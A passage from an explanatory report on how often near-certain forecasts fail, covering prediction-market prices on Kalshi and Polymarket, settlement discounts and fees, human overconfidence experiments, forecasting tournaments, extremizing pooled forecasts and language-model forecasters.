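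The results for likely outcomes are steadier. Polymarket contracts bought at 90 cents or more won between 0.27 and 0.82 percentage points more often than their prices implied, depending on how they were counted. If their average price was 97 cents, they failed between 2.2 and 2.7 percent of the time instead of 3 percent. The gains shrank toward zero as the price approached a dollar. Sports favourites were an exception, losing about 0.2 percent when each contract counted equally.

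### The recalibration slope

A single average can hide opposite errors in different kinds of market. Le measured these errors by topic with a logistic recalibration slope, using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. The method fits the formula

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the price in dollars and $q$ is how often contracts at that price win. If $a$ is zero, the formula raises the odds implied by the price to the power $b$. A slope $b$ of 1 means that prices are calibrated. A slope above 1 means underconfidence, with prices too close to 50 cents, and a slope below 1 means overconfidence.

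For example, a price of 70 cents implies odds of 2.33 to 1. Political contracts on Kalshi had a slope of 1.83 between two days and a month before closing. Raising 2.33 to the power 1.83 gives odds of about 4.7 to 1, or a probability of 83 percent. The table gives some of Le's slopes for Kalshi by time to closing.

| Topic | Under 1 hour | 12–24 hours | 2 days to 1 week | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
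| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

Political prices were underconfident at almost every time horizon, and weather prices were overconfident in the last two days. The same pattern appears without the formula. Political contracts priced at 75 cents won about 89 percent of the time, compared with about 69 percent for weather contracts at that price. Political prices were also too close to 50 cents on Polymarket, where the average slope was 1.45. Le suggests that traders with strong opposing convictions keep political prices away from the extremes, and that weather traders overreact to new forecasts, but the data can't confirm either explanation.

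Political prices were the worst calibrated in Le's data, yet they were also the best at separating events that happened from events that didn't. *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton thesis on Polymarket, similarly finds the highest forecasting skill in politics. Its overall slope is 1.112 across 188,509 markets.

Le's slopes shouldn't be applied to a 99-cent price, because the main analysis leaves out trades below 5 or above 95 cents, where a single cent has too much influence on the slope. Moving from 98 to 99 cents, for example, about doubles the implied odds, from 49 to 99. At 99 cents, the political slope of 1.83 would give a failure rate of about 1 in 4,500, while the weather slope for the last hour, 0.69, would give 1 in 25. When Le repeated the analysis with prices from 1 to 99 cents, topic, time and trade size explained 86 percent of the variation in slopes, compared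 with 87 percent in the main analysis. That suggests a similar pattern, but it doesn't give the failure rate at 99 cents.

The slopes are also less certain than they would be if every trade were independent. When Le accounted for correlation between trades on the same event, the standard errors grew roughly 50-fold. Since a standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, this is equivalent to roughly one independent observation for every 2,500 trades. About half of the variation between slopes was noise. Political markets were still underconfident after this correction.

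### Overconfident favourites in the final hours

Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, found the same overpricing in Polymarket's weather contracts. They studied 2,189 markets on the daily high temperature in ten cities, where traders choose among several temperature ranges. Six hours before the day's peak temperature, ranges priced between 75 and 95 cents won about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied.

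The researchers then tested betting against such favourites in July 2026, in the last 12 hours before the peak. The 184 bets cost about 13 cents a share on average, and 20.7 percent of the shares won. The profit was about 51 cents per dollar bet after fees, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 103 cents. This excludes the gap between buying and selling prices, so real traders would have earned less.

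Weather contracts at 99 cents are probably not as overpriced. In the data that Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe used, Polymarket weather contracts bought at 90 cents or more earned 0.5 percent when each contract counted equally, and about zero when each dollar counted equally. Those purchases came from all stages of the markets, including days before the peak, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that the overpricing is mainly in favourites that still have a real chance of losing.

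Sports prices err the other way in the last few minutes. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) examined contracts on basketball, baseball and ice hockey games and found them well calibrated midway through trading. In the ten minutes before settlement, cheap contracts won much less often than their prices implied, and expensive ones won more often. The paper suggests that traders with losing positions buy the other side as insurance. This trading doesn't affect a live win-probability model, so a market price and a model's forecast for the same game can be wrong in opposite directions.

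Someone can also manipulate the outcome of a contract. Polymarket lists contracts on whether the price of Bitcoin will rise or fall over a few minutes. Bitcoin Magazine reports on an analysis of pushes, sudden moves in the price that partly reversed within ten seconds. When one side had a 90 to 100 percent chance before the close and a push went against it, that side lost 34 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent without a push.

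Part of that difference arises because a push is defined as a move against the favourite. Even rare pushes can matter, since the overall miss rate would rise from 1 percent to about 1.3 percent if they hit one near-certain contract in a hundred. In the data Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe used, crypto contracts of all kinds made up 67 percent of Polymarket purchases but only a quarter of the money.

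### Why 96 cents may mean near certainty

For months in 2025, traders on Polymarket could buy No for about 96 cents in a market on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. The delay before payout explains this price better than a 4 percent chance of the Second Coming does (Gebele and Matthes, 2026, *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*). A trader who put $1,000 into No would earn about 4.2 percent, but only after leaving the money on the platform for most of a year. Anyone who could earn as much elsewhere had no reason to pay more than 96 cents, however sure they were of the outcome.

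Gebele and Matthes write the price as

$$\text{price} = \text{probability} \times D(\tau), \qquad D(\tau) = e^{-r\tau}$$

Here $\tau$ is the time until the winner can collect the money, and $r$ is the yearly return that traders demand for waiting. The factor $D$ is 1 for an immediate payment and falls as the wait grows. The settlement discount is the part of the gap between the price and one dollar that compensates traders for this wait and for the risk that something goes wrong with the platform.

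They estimated $r$ from contracts that had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least seven consecutive days. For each length of time until payout, they calculated the yearly return to a buyer at the very highest prices, assuming those prices reflected almost no doubt. The average return was between 3.1 and 6.9 percent a year, depending on how narrowly they defined the highest prices. Any doubt left in the prices would make these estimates too high.

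Near-certain contracts won more often than their unadjusted prices implied, and the gap grew by about 1.7 percentage points for every extra 100 days until settlement. Correcting prices for the waiting discount reduced this growth by 48 to 88 percent. Across contracts at all prices, the correction removed about 20 percent of the calibration error for those more than 180 days from settlement, but only about 1 percent for those within 30 days.

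Their sample is of little use for estimating how often near-certain prices fail, however, because they excluded markets in which the price later reversed sharply. The exclusion was reasonable for measuring the price of waiting, but it makes the favourites look safer than they were.

Page and Clemen proposed the same mechanism in 2013, based on InTrade prices. Bürgi and colleagues summarise their finding as follows: well over ten days before closing, favourites were priced too low and longshots too high, and the bias disappeared close to the end. The discount for waiting explains both errors because Yes and No together pay exactly one dollar. If the wait lowers the price of a sure No to 96 cents, an impossible Yes costs 4 cents.

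Discounting can't explain the bias in contracts that are about to settle, though. A 99-cent contract that is sure to pay $1 within a week returns about 1 percent in seven days, or about 69 percent a year compounded. If traders pass up that return, they must have some doubt about the outcome or face other costs.

A market's rules also affect the discount. Suppose three candidates are running and a trader holds No on A and No on B. At least one of these contracts will pay a dollar, because A and B can't both win, and both will pay if C wins. Some Polymarket markets therefore let the trader swap the pair for a dollar now and a Yes on C, which frees most of the money early. With eight candidates and a discount of 4 percent, a sure No should cost about 99.4 cents, while an equally sure contract with the same wait but no swap would cost 96. Kalshi pays interest on the money traders have tied up,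 and its near-certain prices stay closer to a dollar than Polymarket's.

Fees have a smaller effect. In the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi charged each side 7 cents times $p(1-p)$ per contract, where $p$ is the price in dollars, and rounded the total for each order up to the next cent. On 100 contracts at 99 cents, the fee was 7 cents, so the buyer had to win 99.07 percent of the time to break even. On a single contract, the fee was one cent, the buyer's entire profit from a win. Makers have since received a discount. *Kalshi's Favorite Lie*, from How Gambling Works, gives fees of $1.75 for the taker and about 44 cents for the maker on 100 contracts priced at 50 cents.

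Makers may also want a profit. In the model that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to their data, makers seek a return of about 4 percent and slightly overestimate their chances. A maker seeking that return would pay only about 96 cents for a contract that was certain to win, even if it settled the next day.

Each of these costs lowers the price of a near-certain contract, so a price between 95 and 99 cents is usually a minimum estimate of the probability. The exception is markets where traders are overconfident, such as the temperature markets in their final hours.

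### When the wrong side gets paid

A contract pays according to an official ruling on what happened, and the ruling can be wrong. River Markets, a company that sells software for trading on these exchanges, reports that Kalshi settled its contract on a game between Western Michigan and Michigan before the game was over and paid the wrong side. Kalshi later reversed the payouts.

On Polymarket, anyone can propose the outcome of a market, and the proposal becomes final if nobody disputes it within two hours. A dispute can go to a vote on UMA, the outside system Polymarket uses for its rulings. Traders in a disputed market are therefore betting on how the voters will read the contract's wording as well as on what happened.

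An exchange's wrong rulings on outcomes matter most near certainty, where they almost always hurt the favourite. Suppose an event has a 99.9 percent chance of happening and the exchange rules wrongly in one case in 500. The contract then has about a 0.3 percent chance of failing to pay, three times the chance that the event doesn't happen. The true rate of wrong rulings is hard to measure because both sides of a dispute usually claim to be right.

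### Turning 99 cents into a range

The first step is to divide the price by the discount factor for the time left, treating any result above 1 as certainty. The table shows the results for a 99-cent contract, using three of the yearly returns that Gebele and Matthes estimated for Polymarket.

| Time to settlement | Chance of failure at 3.1% a year | At 4.4% a year | At 6.9% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
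| 1 week | 0.94% | 0.92% | 0.87% |
| 30 days | 0.75% | 0.65% | 0.46% |
| 90 days | 0.26% | 0 | 0 |

With a week to go, the discount makes almost no difference. With three months to go, a 99-cent price is compatible with complete certainty.

The gap between buying and selling prices also makes the implied probability uncertain. On one day in May 2025, Kalshi's market on whether April inflation would exceed 0.3 percent had a last price of 28 cents, but buying Yes cost 32. The range from 28 to 32 cents describes that market more fairly than either number alone. For the contract at 99 cents with 30 days left, suppose that buyers offer 98.9 cents and sellers ask 99.1. The chance of failure is then between about 0.36 percent, using the higher price and the largest discount, and 0.86 percent, using the lower price and the smallest discount.

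That is the chance that the contract doesn't pay. Subtracting the chance of a wrong ruling from it gives the chance that the event doesn't happen. If the chance of a wrong ruling is between zero and 0.2 percent, the event has a probability of roughly 99.1 to 99.8 percent.

This calculation assumes that traders are calibrated after accounting for waiting and wrong rulings. Where similar contracts have a past record, it is a better guide because it reflects the traders' mistakes as well as the discount and fees. For Kalshi contracts at 99 cents, Becker's figures give a probability of 98.4 percent if the last buyer was a taker and 99.6 percent if it was a maker. Both are averages over contracts that may be much safer or riskier than one another, because even a contract that is almost sure to win can't trade above 99 cents on Kalshi.

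## Experts, forecasting tournaments and AI forecasters

When ESPN's models or Kalshi's traders give an outcome a 99 percent chance, it fails to happen about 1 or 2 percent of the time. People who claim 99 percent confidence based only on their own judgment are usually wrong between 10 and 30 percent of the time.

### Certainty in the laboratory

Psychologists measure confidence with questions whose answers are already known. In 1977 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Participants gave odds that their answer was right, from 1 to 1 up to a million to 1. About 1 percent of the answers given at 100 to 1 should have been wrong, but 27 percent were. Answers given at odds between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1 were wrong 10 to 15 percent of the time.

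As the stated odds rose 10,000-fold, from 100 to 1 to a million to 1, the actual odds of being right rose only from about 2.7 to 1 to about 9 to 1. That is a recalibration slope of about 0.13 on the scale Le used for market prices, where a calibrated forecaster has a slope of 1. People were right a little more often when they stated higher odds, but above 100 to 1 a listener could learn almost nothing from how high the odds were.

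In *Probability and Predictions*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2017) gives somewhat lower error rates for experiments of this kind. By his figures, people were wrong about 20 percent of the time when they stated 99 percent confidence, 15 percent when they put their chance of error at one in 100,000, and 5 percent when they put it at one in a million. That last error rate is still 50,000 times what people claimed.

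Fischhoff and colleagues tested whether participants were overconfident because they didn't understand odds or because they didn't care. After a 20-minute lecture on how odds relate to probabilities, participants still said 1,000 to 1 when 5 to 1 would have been accurate. In another version, 13 of 19 participants agreed to bet money on the answers they had rated at 50 to 1 or better. They were wrong on 12 percent of those answers, when calibrated odds would imply an error rate of at most 2 percent.

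People do no better when they have to give a range. In *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, a 1969 study published in 1982, Alpert and Raiffa asked for 98 percent intervals. For a quantity such as yearly egg production in the United States, each participant named a low figure and a high figure, with a 1 percent chance that the truth lay below the low one and the same chance that it lay above the high one. More than 40 percent of the true values fell outside the intervals, when only 2 percent should have. Each interval amounts to two 99 percent forecasts, so the miss rate per forecast was more than 20 percent. Other participants had to name "astonishingly" low and high values, and the truth still fell outside 38 percent of the time.

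Alpert and Raiffa then showed people their results, explained calibration at length and gave them new questions. The share of true values outside the 98 percent intervals fell from 34 to 19 percent, still more than nine times the 2 percent expected with good calibration.

Later experiments had similar results. *Calibration of Probabilities*, by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and the psychologist Lawrence Phillips, reviewed the early experiments for the US Defense Department. *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, reports that 90 percent intervals contain the truth as little as half the time. Soll and colleagues think people know that their best guess may be off, but don't know how much to widen the range to allow for it. Wang made a similar mistake in 2016 by allowing too little for an error shared across polls.

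### The objection about trick questions

Some psychologists think these experiments make people look worse than they are. In 1991 Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting argued that people who don't know an answer fall back on a cue that usually works. Someone asked whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants might reason, correctly, that Bonn is probably larger because it was the seat of government. But quiz writers like surprising answers, so they pick cases where the usual cue fails. When the researchers drew pairs of German cities at random instead, overconfidence disappeared.

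Suppose a cue gives the right answer for 99 percent of all pairs, and someone who relies on it always states 99 percent confidence. If the cue fails on one in ten pairs in a quiz, this person will be wrong 10 percent of the time, though the same confidence would have been accurate on randomly chosen pairs.

Unfairly selected quiz questions probably explain part of the laboratory error, and perhaps much of it. This objection is a weaker defence of near-certain forecasts than of confidence in general. The experiments with cities compared average confidence with average accuracy, and the averages can match at around 70 percent while answers given at 99 percent are wrong several times more often than they should be. Experts also face selected questions in their normal work, rather than randomly drawn ones. A minister consults an analyst because a case looks unusual, and a patient sees a specialist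 because the ordinary explanation has failed.

### Tetlock's experts

Over about 20 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 probability estimates about real events from 284 experts in fields such as political science, economics and journalism. He published the project in 2005. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (Epstein, 2019) reports that 15 percent of the events the experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and that more than a quarter of those they called a sure thing did not. A review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book with Dan Gardner, also gives the 15 percent figure.

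Part of this error comes from the way Tetlock collected the forecasts. *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of the project, explains that experts usually divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping its position or gaining strength at the next election. An expert who thought an outcome had a 3 percent chance had to choose between 0 and 1 point and would probably have written 0. Rounding like this could produce a miss rate of up to about 5 percent among the zeros, but not 15 percent.

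The two failure rates are also linked, because one of the three outcomes has to happen. Whenever an expert gave ten points to an outcome that didn't occur, one of the two zeros was wrong as well. If a quarter of the sure things failed and every zero came from a forecast that gave ten points to another outcome, about one zero in eight would fail. That is close to the recorded 15 percent, so "impossible" events may have happened largely because "certain" ones didn't.

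Readers have sometimes overstated these results. Epstein calls the experts "horrific forecasters" and says their specialty and experience made no difference. *Long range subjective probability*, a later paper by Tetlock and colleagues, describes the original findings as complex and says that reviewers eager to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts did. Experts who are wrong about a quarter of the outcomes they call certain can still know a good deal. If they had given all those outcomes a 75 percent chance, their forecasts would have been calibrated and useful.

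### National security officials

The largest study of professionals since then is Friedman (2025), *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth, surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partner countries, all attending one of four defence colleges. Each participant estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements were about present facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some were about future events, such as a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by the end of 2022.

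The officials answered 0 or 100 percent in 6,835 of their judgments, and more than a quarter of these answers, over 1,700, were wrong. On the Brier score, where lower is better, an answer of 0 or 100 percent scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, so these answers averaged more than 0.25. The officials would have done better on these questions by answering 50 percent every time, which scores exactly 0.25.

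Friedman compares the officials with volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, and with online workers who took one of the same surveys. The table shows how often statements came true at two levels of confidence.

| Stated chance | Officials | Tournament volunteers | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| 95% | 62% | 85% | 55% |

The comparison with the volunteers isn't like for like, because they answered different questions, had longer to think and received scores. The online workers answered the same questions as one group of officials. The workers were right no more often at 95 percent confidence than at 80, whereas the officials were right more often when they were more confident.

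Expressing confidence in words instead of numbers did not help. In part of the study, officials chose from the phrases that US intelligence agencies recommend. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time. Statements they gave a "remote chance" were true 12 percent of the time, although the two phrases express the same degree of confidence in opposite directions. US guidelines now define "almost certain" as 95 to 99 percent.

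The difference between 32 and 12 percent points to a second bias, toward believing whatever statement the question contains. Friedman tested this by asking some officials for the chance that the Islamist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two answers should add up to about 100 percent, but across 280 such pairs the sum averaged 110 percent, and it exceeded 100 percent in 244 of them. A near-certain "yes" from these officials was therefore less reliable than a near-certain "no". Anyone who wants a fair figure can ask the question both ways, ideally of different experts.

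Friedman's main reservation is that officials put less effort into a survey than into a real decision, so the results describe their intuitions. Assessments that go through drafting and review can be underconfident instead, as Friedman notes in citing a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit. Another study he cites, by Nicholas Miller, found that US estimates of which countries would build nuclear weapons started out very overconfident and improved over the years. Intuitions still matter because leaders often decide quickly. In Friedman's account, senior members of the George W. Bush administration did little systematic work on the long-term risks before invading Iraq.

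### Economists, doctors and weather forecasters

Economists provide a longer record. Every quarter the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks professional forecasters how likely it is that growth and inflation will fall in each of several ranges. *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), a summary of one analysis of these forecasts, reports that the economists were 53 percent confident on average and correct 23 percent of the time. They showed little optimistic bias and were too sure of both their good and bad forecasts for the economy.

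Whether economists are overconfident depends on how far ahead they forecast. *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, compares economists' squared errors from 1982 to 2022 with the variance that their own forecasts implied. The ratio of squared errors to variance should average 1 if the economists judged their uncertainty correctly. It was between 2 and 4 for forecasts one to two years ahead, which means they were overconfident, and below 1 for forecasts less than a year ahead, which means they were slightly underconfident.

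A ratio of 2 has a large effect near certainty. Suppose an economist's forecast implies a 99 percent chance that inflation will stay below some level. If errors follow a normal distribution, that level is 2.33 of the economist's own standard deviations above the central forecast. Inflation will exceed it 5 percent of the time if the true variance is twice the economist's, and 12 percent of the time if it is four times the economist's. The ratios are quite uncertain, especially for inflation, where the data can't rule out perfect calibration.

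Doctors and weather forecasters both estimate probabilities in their work, but their records are very different. In a 1981 study, doctors estimated the chance of pneumonia in about 1,500 patients with a cough, and X-rays then showed who had it. Among patients to whom the doctors gave nearly a 90 percent chance, fewer than a quarter had pneumonia. In a 2001 study of 126 patients who had died in intensive care, autopsies showed that doctors who had been "completely certain" of the diagnosis were wrong 40 percent of the time. The 40 percent figure overstates doctors' usual error rate, because the study included only patients who died, and patients with a wrong diagnosis are probably more likely to die.

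Weather forecasters are known for good calibration. When the meteorologists Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler checked American rain forecasts in the 1970s, the stated chances of rain closely matched how often it rained. Forecasters find out within a day whether they were right, hundreds of times a year, while a doctor who sends a patient home may never learn what was wrong. Doctors also have a reason to state a high chance of pneumonia, because missing a case does more harm than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, whereas nobody gains from rain forecasts that are regularly too high.

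Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because the two groups also face different problems. Weather forecasters start with computer models and long records of similar days, and they can easily look up the base rate of rain. It is hard to tell how much of their track record comes from learning from feedback and how much from having good models and data.

### Forecasters who keep score

The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped lead, tried to give amateurs the conditions his experts had lacked. It entered a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran to improve geopolitical forecasting. Over three years, 2,860 volunteers made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by a given date. They could update their forecasts at any time and saw their Brier scores on a public leaderboard.

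Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, found that the volunteers were well calibrated overall. On average they were 65.4 percent sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and it happened 63.3 percent of the time. They were less well calibrated near certainty. Forecasts at 95 percent came true 90 percent of the time, so they were wrong twice as often as claimed. Forecasts at 100 percent came true only 84 percent of the time, less often than those at 95 percent.

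About 7.8 percent of all forecasts, roughly 38,600, were at 100 percent, and about 6,200 of these failed. The 38,600 forecasts covered at most 344 questions, so a few surprising outcomes could account for a large share of the failures.

The worst extreme forecasts came early in a question's life. Moore and colleagues compare the people who made them to baseball players swinging for a home run. Leaderboards encourage such bets, as do the contests that Paleka and colleagues criticised.

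The choice of questions also affects the miss rate. IARPA left out events that its staff thought had less than a 10 percent or more than a 90 percent chance of happening. A volunteer who said 100 percent on the first day was therefore contradicting the people who wrote the question, and certainty is most likely to be a mistake in such cases. The same volunteers would probably have a lower miss rate on ordinary questions, which include easy ones.

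The essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb has complained that success in a forecasting tournament does not show an ability to forecast rare disasters. A slightly better forecast of next year's temperature is of little use if the forecaster overlooks a one-in-10,000 chance of a sudden three-degree jump. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that the agency sponsoring the tournament wanted questions that were neither hopeless nor trivial and that would be settled soon.

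Tetlock and colleagues concede that they expect the benefit of their methods to shrink toward zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows at what point it disappears. They still think it is worth trying to forecast rare events, because anyone deciding which disasters to prepare for relies on some probability, stated or not. A president who raised their estimate of the chance of a pandemic from 1 to 10 percent in late 2019 would have had good reason to act differently, and more reason if the advisers who gave the estimate had a track record the president could check.

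Metaculus, a website founded in 2015, scores public forecasts on a much wider range of questions and publishes a calibration curve for its community. It accepts only probabilities between 0.1 and 99.9 percent, so no forecast can receive an infinite penalty under logarithmic scoring. On such a site, the bin for 99 percent forecasts can include many that took no skill. If a question asks whether something will happen by the end of the year, and it hasn't happened by late December, the forecast drifts to 99 percent "no". Counting only the first 99 percent forecast on each question, as in the tests of live sports models, avoids most of this problem.

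Some people publish and score their own predictions. Alexander did so every year on the blog Slate Star Codex, but each list usually had only a handful of items at 99 percent. At five a year, he would need 60 years without a miss to reach the 299 forecasts that establish a miss rate of 1 percent or less.

### What training and practice change

Moore and colleagues assigned volunteers at random to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training. The training taught them to ask how often similar events had happened, average several opinions and beware of overconfidence.

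| Condition | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

One hour of training cut overconfidence by more than half in people who worked alone, and the effect lasted through the year. Working in teams mainly improved accuracy. But accuracy still dropped at 100 percent in all four groups, so even trained forecasters were unreliable when they claimed certainty.

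Friedman got a similar result with two minutes of training. In some groups of officials, a randomly chosen half first read a short note showing how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the others, and greater caution accounted for 91 percent of the improvement. The note helped, but the officials who read it still did worse than someone who answered 50 percent to everything. Learning to say 80 percent instead of 95 is also easier than learning which statements deserve 99.

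In Moore and colleagues' data, people in their third year of forecasting were no better calibrated than people in their first. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock says that practice on one kind of question helps only modestly with other kinds. Someone who learns to be well calibrated about poker hands will not necessarily be well calibrated about the weather or the effects of interest rates, so he advises people to train on questions like those they care about.

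Nearly all the forecasters with good records had fast feedback, many similar questions and a public score, and Tetlock's experts had none of these. For forecasts near certainty, feedback is slow even under ideal conditions. A calibrated forecaster who makes 100 forecasts a year at 99 percent is wrong about once a year, and that miss looks just like bad luck. Someone who is wrong on 5 percent of such forecasts has about five misses a year and could learn from them, but only by writing the forecasts down and counting.

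### Why pooled forecasts are too cautious

The average of many people's forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts, but it has a calibration problem of its own. In a master class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock gives the example of a group of advisers who all say 75 percent. Whether 75 percent is the right conclusion depends on how the advisers reached their estimates.

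Suppose several advisers each put the probability of an event at 75 percent. If they all read the same report, their combined forecast should also be 75 percent. If instead each started from even odds and saw a separate piece of evidence that multiplied the odds by three, two advisers together should reach 9 to 1, or 90 percent, and five should reach 243 to 1, or 99.6 percent. The average of their forecasts stays at 75 percent however many advisers there are, so it can be underconfident even though every adviser is calibrated.

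A second cause is that the scale stops at 100 percent. If nine people say 99.9 percent and a tenth, who hasn't been following the news, says 50, the average is 94.9 percent. No one can give a forecast high enough to offset the tenth person's, so errors near the top of the scale pull the average down.

"Extremizing" corrects for this by pushing the average away from 50 percent:

$$p' = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

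Here $p$ is the pooled forecast and $k$ is a number that the analyst chooses. The formula raises the odds to the power $k$, as Le's recalibration formula does with market prices when its first term is zero. With $k = 1$ the forecast stays the same. A pooled forecast of 90 percent has odds of 9 to 1, so $k = 2$ makes the odds 81 to 1, or 98.8 percent.

| Pooled forecast | After extremizing, $k = 1.5$ | After extremizing, $k = 2$ |
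|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.1% | 84.5% |
| 90% | 96.4% | 98.8% |
| 95% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

In the adviser example, the correct $k$ is the number of advisers if their evidence is entirely separate, and 1 if it is all the same. For real groups, it is somewhere in between. Moore and colleagues describe a method from the Good Judgment Project that averages the logarithms of the odds, gives less weight to old forecasts and extremizes by an amount that reflects how much information the forecasters share. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) write that extremizing was part of how the project won its tournaments.

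Extremizing is much riskier near certainty than in the middle of the scale. Squaring the odds ($k = 2$) turns a pooled forecast of 99 percent into 99.99 percent, which cuts the implied failure rate from one in 100 to about one in 9,800. If an analyst uses $k = 2$ where 1.5 would be accurate, pooled forecasts of 95 percent are published as about 99.7 percent but fail 1.2 percent of the time, about four times the implied rate.

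Analysts would not notice the mistake if they chose $k$ in the usual way, by picking the value that gives the best Brier score on past questions. In the same example, the wrong $k$ worsens the Brier score nearly 50 times as much on a 70 percent forecast as on a 95 percent one. Questions in the middle therefore determine $k$, and the analyst applies it at the extremes without having tested it there. If the past questions come from a tournament that left out everything below 10 and above 90 percent, the analyst has even less data to test it on.

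Extremizing is also risky when forecasts share evidence. The election models of 2016 all relied on much the same polls. Extremizing the average of five such models at 90 percent with $k = 2$ would give 98.8 percent, although the models had little separate evidence. It seems safest to extremize only forecasts from people who know different things, and to stop well short of 99 percent unless a count of past misses at that level supports going further.

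### Language models as forecasters

In ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, language models and people forecast future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. In October 2025 the institute reported that superforecasters, the most accurate of the tournament volunteers, were still ahead of the best model, but that models would match them around the end of 2026 if the trend continued. In summer 2025 an AI system from the British start-up Mantic finished eighth in a Metaculus contest, ahead of most of the human entrants. Much stronger models have since replaced those behind both results.

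Early AI forecasters tended to be too cautious near 0 and 100 percent. In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues at Berkeley built a system that searched the news before forecasting. It compared best with the human crowd on questions where the crowd was unsure. When the crowd was nearly certain, the system hedged, perhaps because developers train chat models to avoid strong claims. Bridgewater, an investment firm, corrected the same tendency in a 2025 system by moving the pooled forecasts closer to 0 or 100 percent, which amounts to extremizing. Analysts fit such a correction to a particular model and set of questions, so applying it to a newer model that hedges less would make the forecasts overconfident.

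Rankings of models are a poor guide to their miss rates at 99 percent, because most use the Brier score, which barely changes with errors in probabilities near certainty. For the same reason, training a model to improve its Brier score gives it almost no incentive to distinguish 99 from 99.9 percent.

In 2026 Don Moore, who was first author on the tournament study, registered an experiment, *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, in which both people and models report a whole distribution of beliefs. A distribution counts as too certain if it is narrower than the true one. This tests for the fault that Alpert and Raiffa found in people's intervals, and it works even if a model never says "99 percent".

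Language models could in principle supply the large samples that people can't. A model can answer a thousand questions in an afternoon, enough to tell a 1 percent miss rate from a 2 percent one if the questions are independent. The quickest way to test a model is to ask about past events and hide the answers, but Paleka and colleagues warn that information from after the forecast date often leaks in through the model's training data or its searches. Leaks distort the results most near certainty, because a model with access to the result will assign it 99 percent and be right, and so will look well calibrated at that confidence level.

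Asking about future events avoids the leak, but researchers must again wait for the outcomes. Shared errors also remain a problem. A developer can run the same model a hundred times and average the answers, which removes some random variation, but all the runs share the same training and usually the same news articles. The right value of $k$ is therefore close to 1. If the runs average 90 percent, treating them as even two independent forecasters would raise the forecast to 98.8 percent without any new evidence.

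## The chance that the reasoning behind a forecast is wrong

Wang's 99 percent forecast of a Clinton win in 2016 was valid only if the polls shared an error of about half a point. Every calculated forecast likewise assumes that its theory, data and arithmetic are good enough. The argument error is the chance that the model, data or reasoning is wrong, and it often accounts for most of the risk that a near-certain forecast fails.

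### Adding the chance of a flaw

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include argument error in a probability. If the event happens, the argument behind the forecast is either sound or unsound. These two cases can't overlap, so their probabilities add up. The probability of each case is the chance of the event in that case, multiplied by the chance of being in it:

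$$P(\text{event}) = p\,s + q\,(1 - s)$$

Here $p$ is the published forecast, the chance of the event if the argument is sound. Someone still has to estimate $s$, the chance that the argument is sound, and $q$, the chance of the event if it isn't.

Suppose a model gives a favourite a 99.9 percent chance of winning. There is a 5 percent chance that the model is badly wrong, and when it is, its favourites still win 70 percent of the time. The favourite's chance is then

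$$0.999 \times 0.95 + 0.70 \times 0.05 = 0.984$$

The favourite's chance of defeat is 1.6 percent, 16 times the model's figure, and 94 percent of that chance comes from cases where the model is wrong. Raising the model's forecast to 100 percent would raise the favourite's chance of winning only from 98.4 to 98.5 percent. The table shows how the result for the 99.9 percent forecast changes with the two estimates.

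| Chance the model is badly wrong | Favourite wins 50% of the time if so | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 97.4% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 89.9% | 93.9% | 97.9% |

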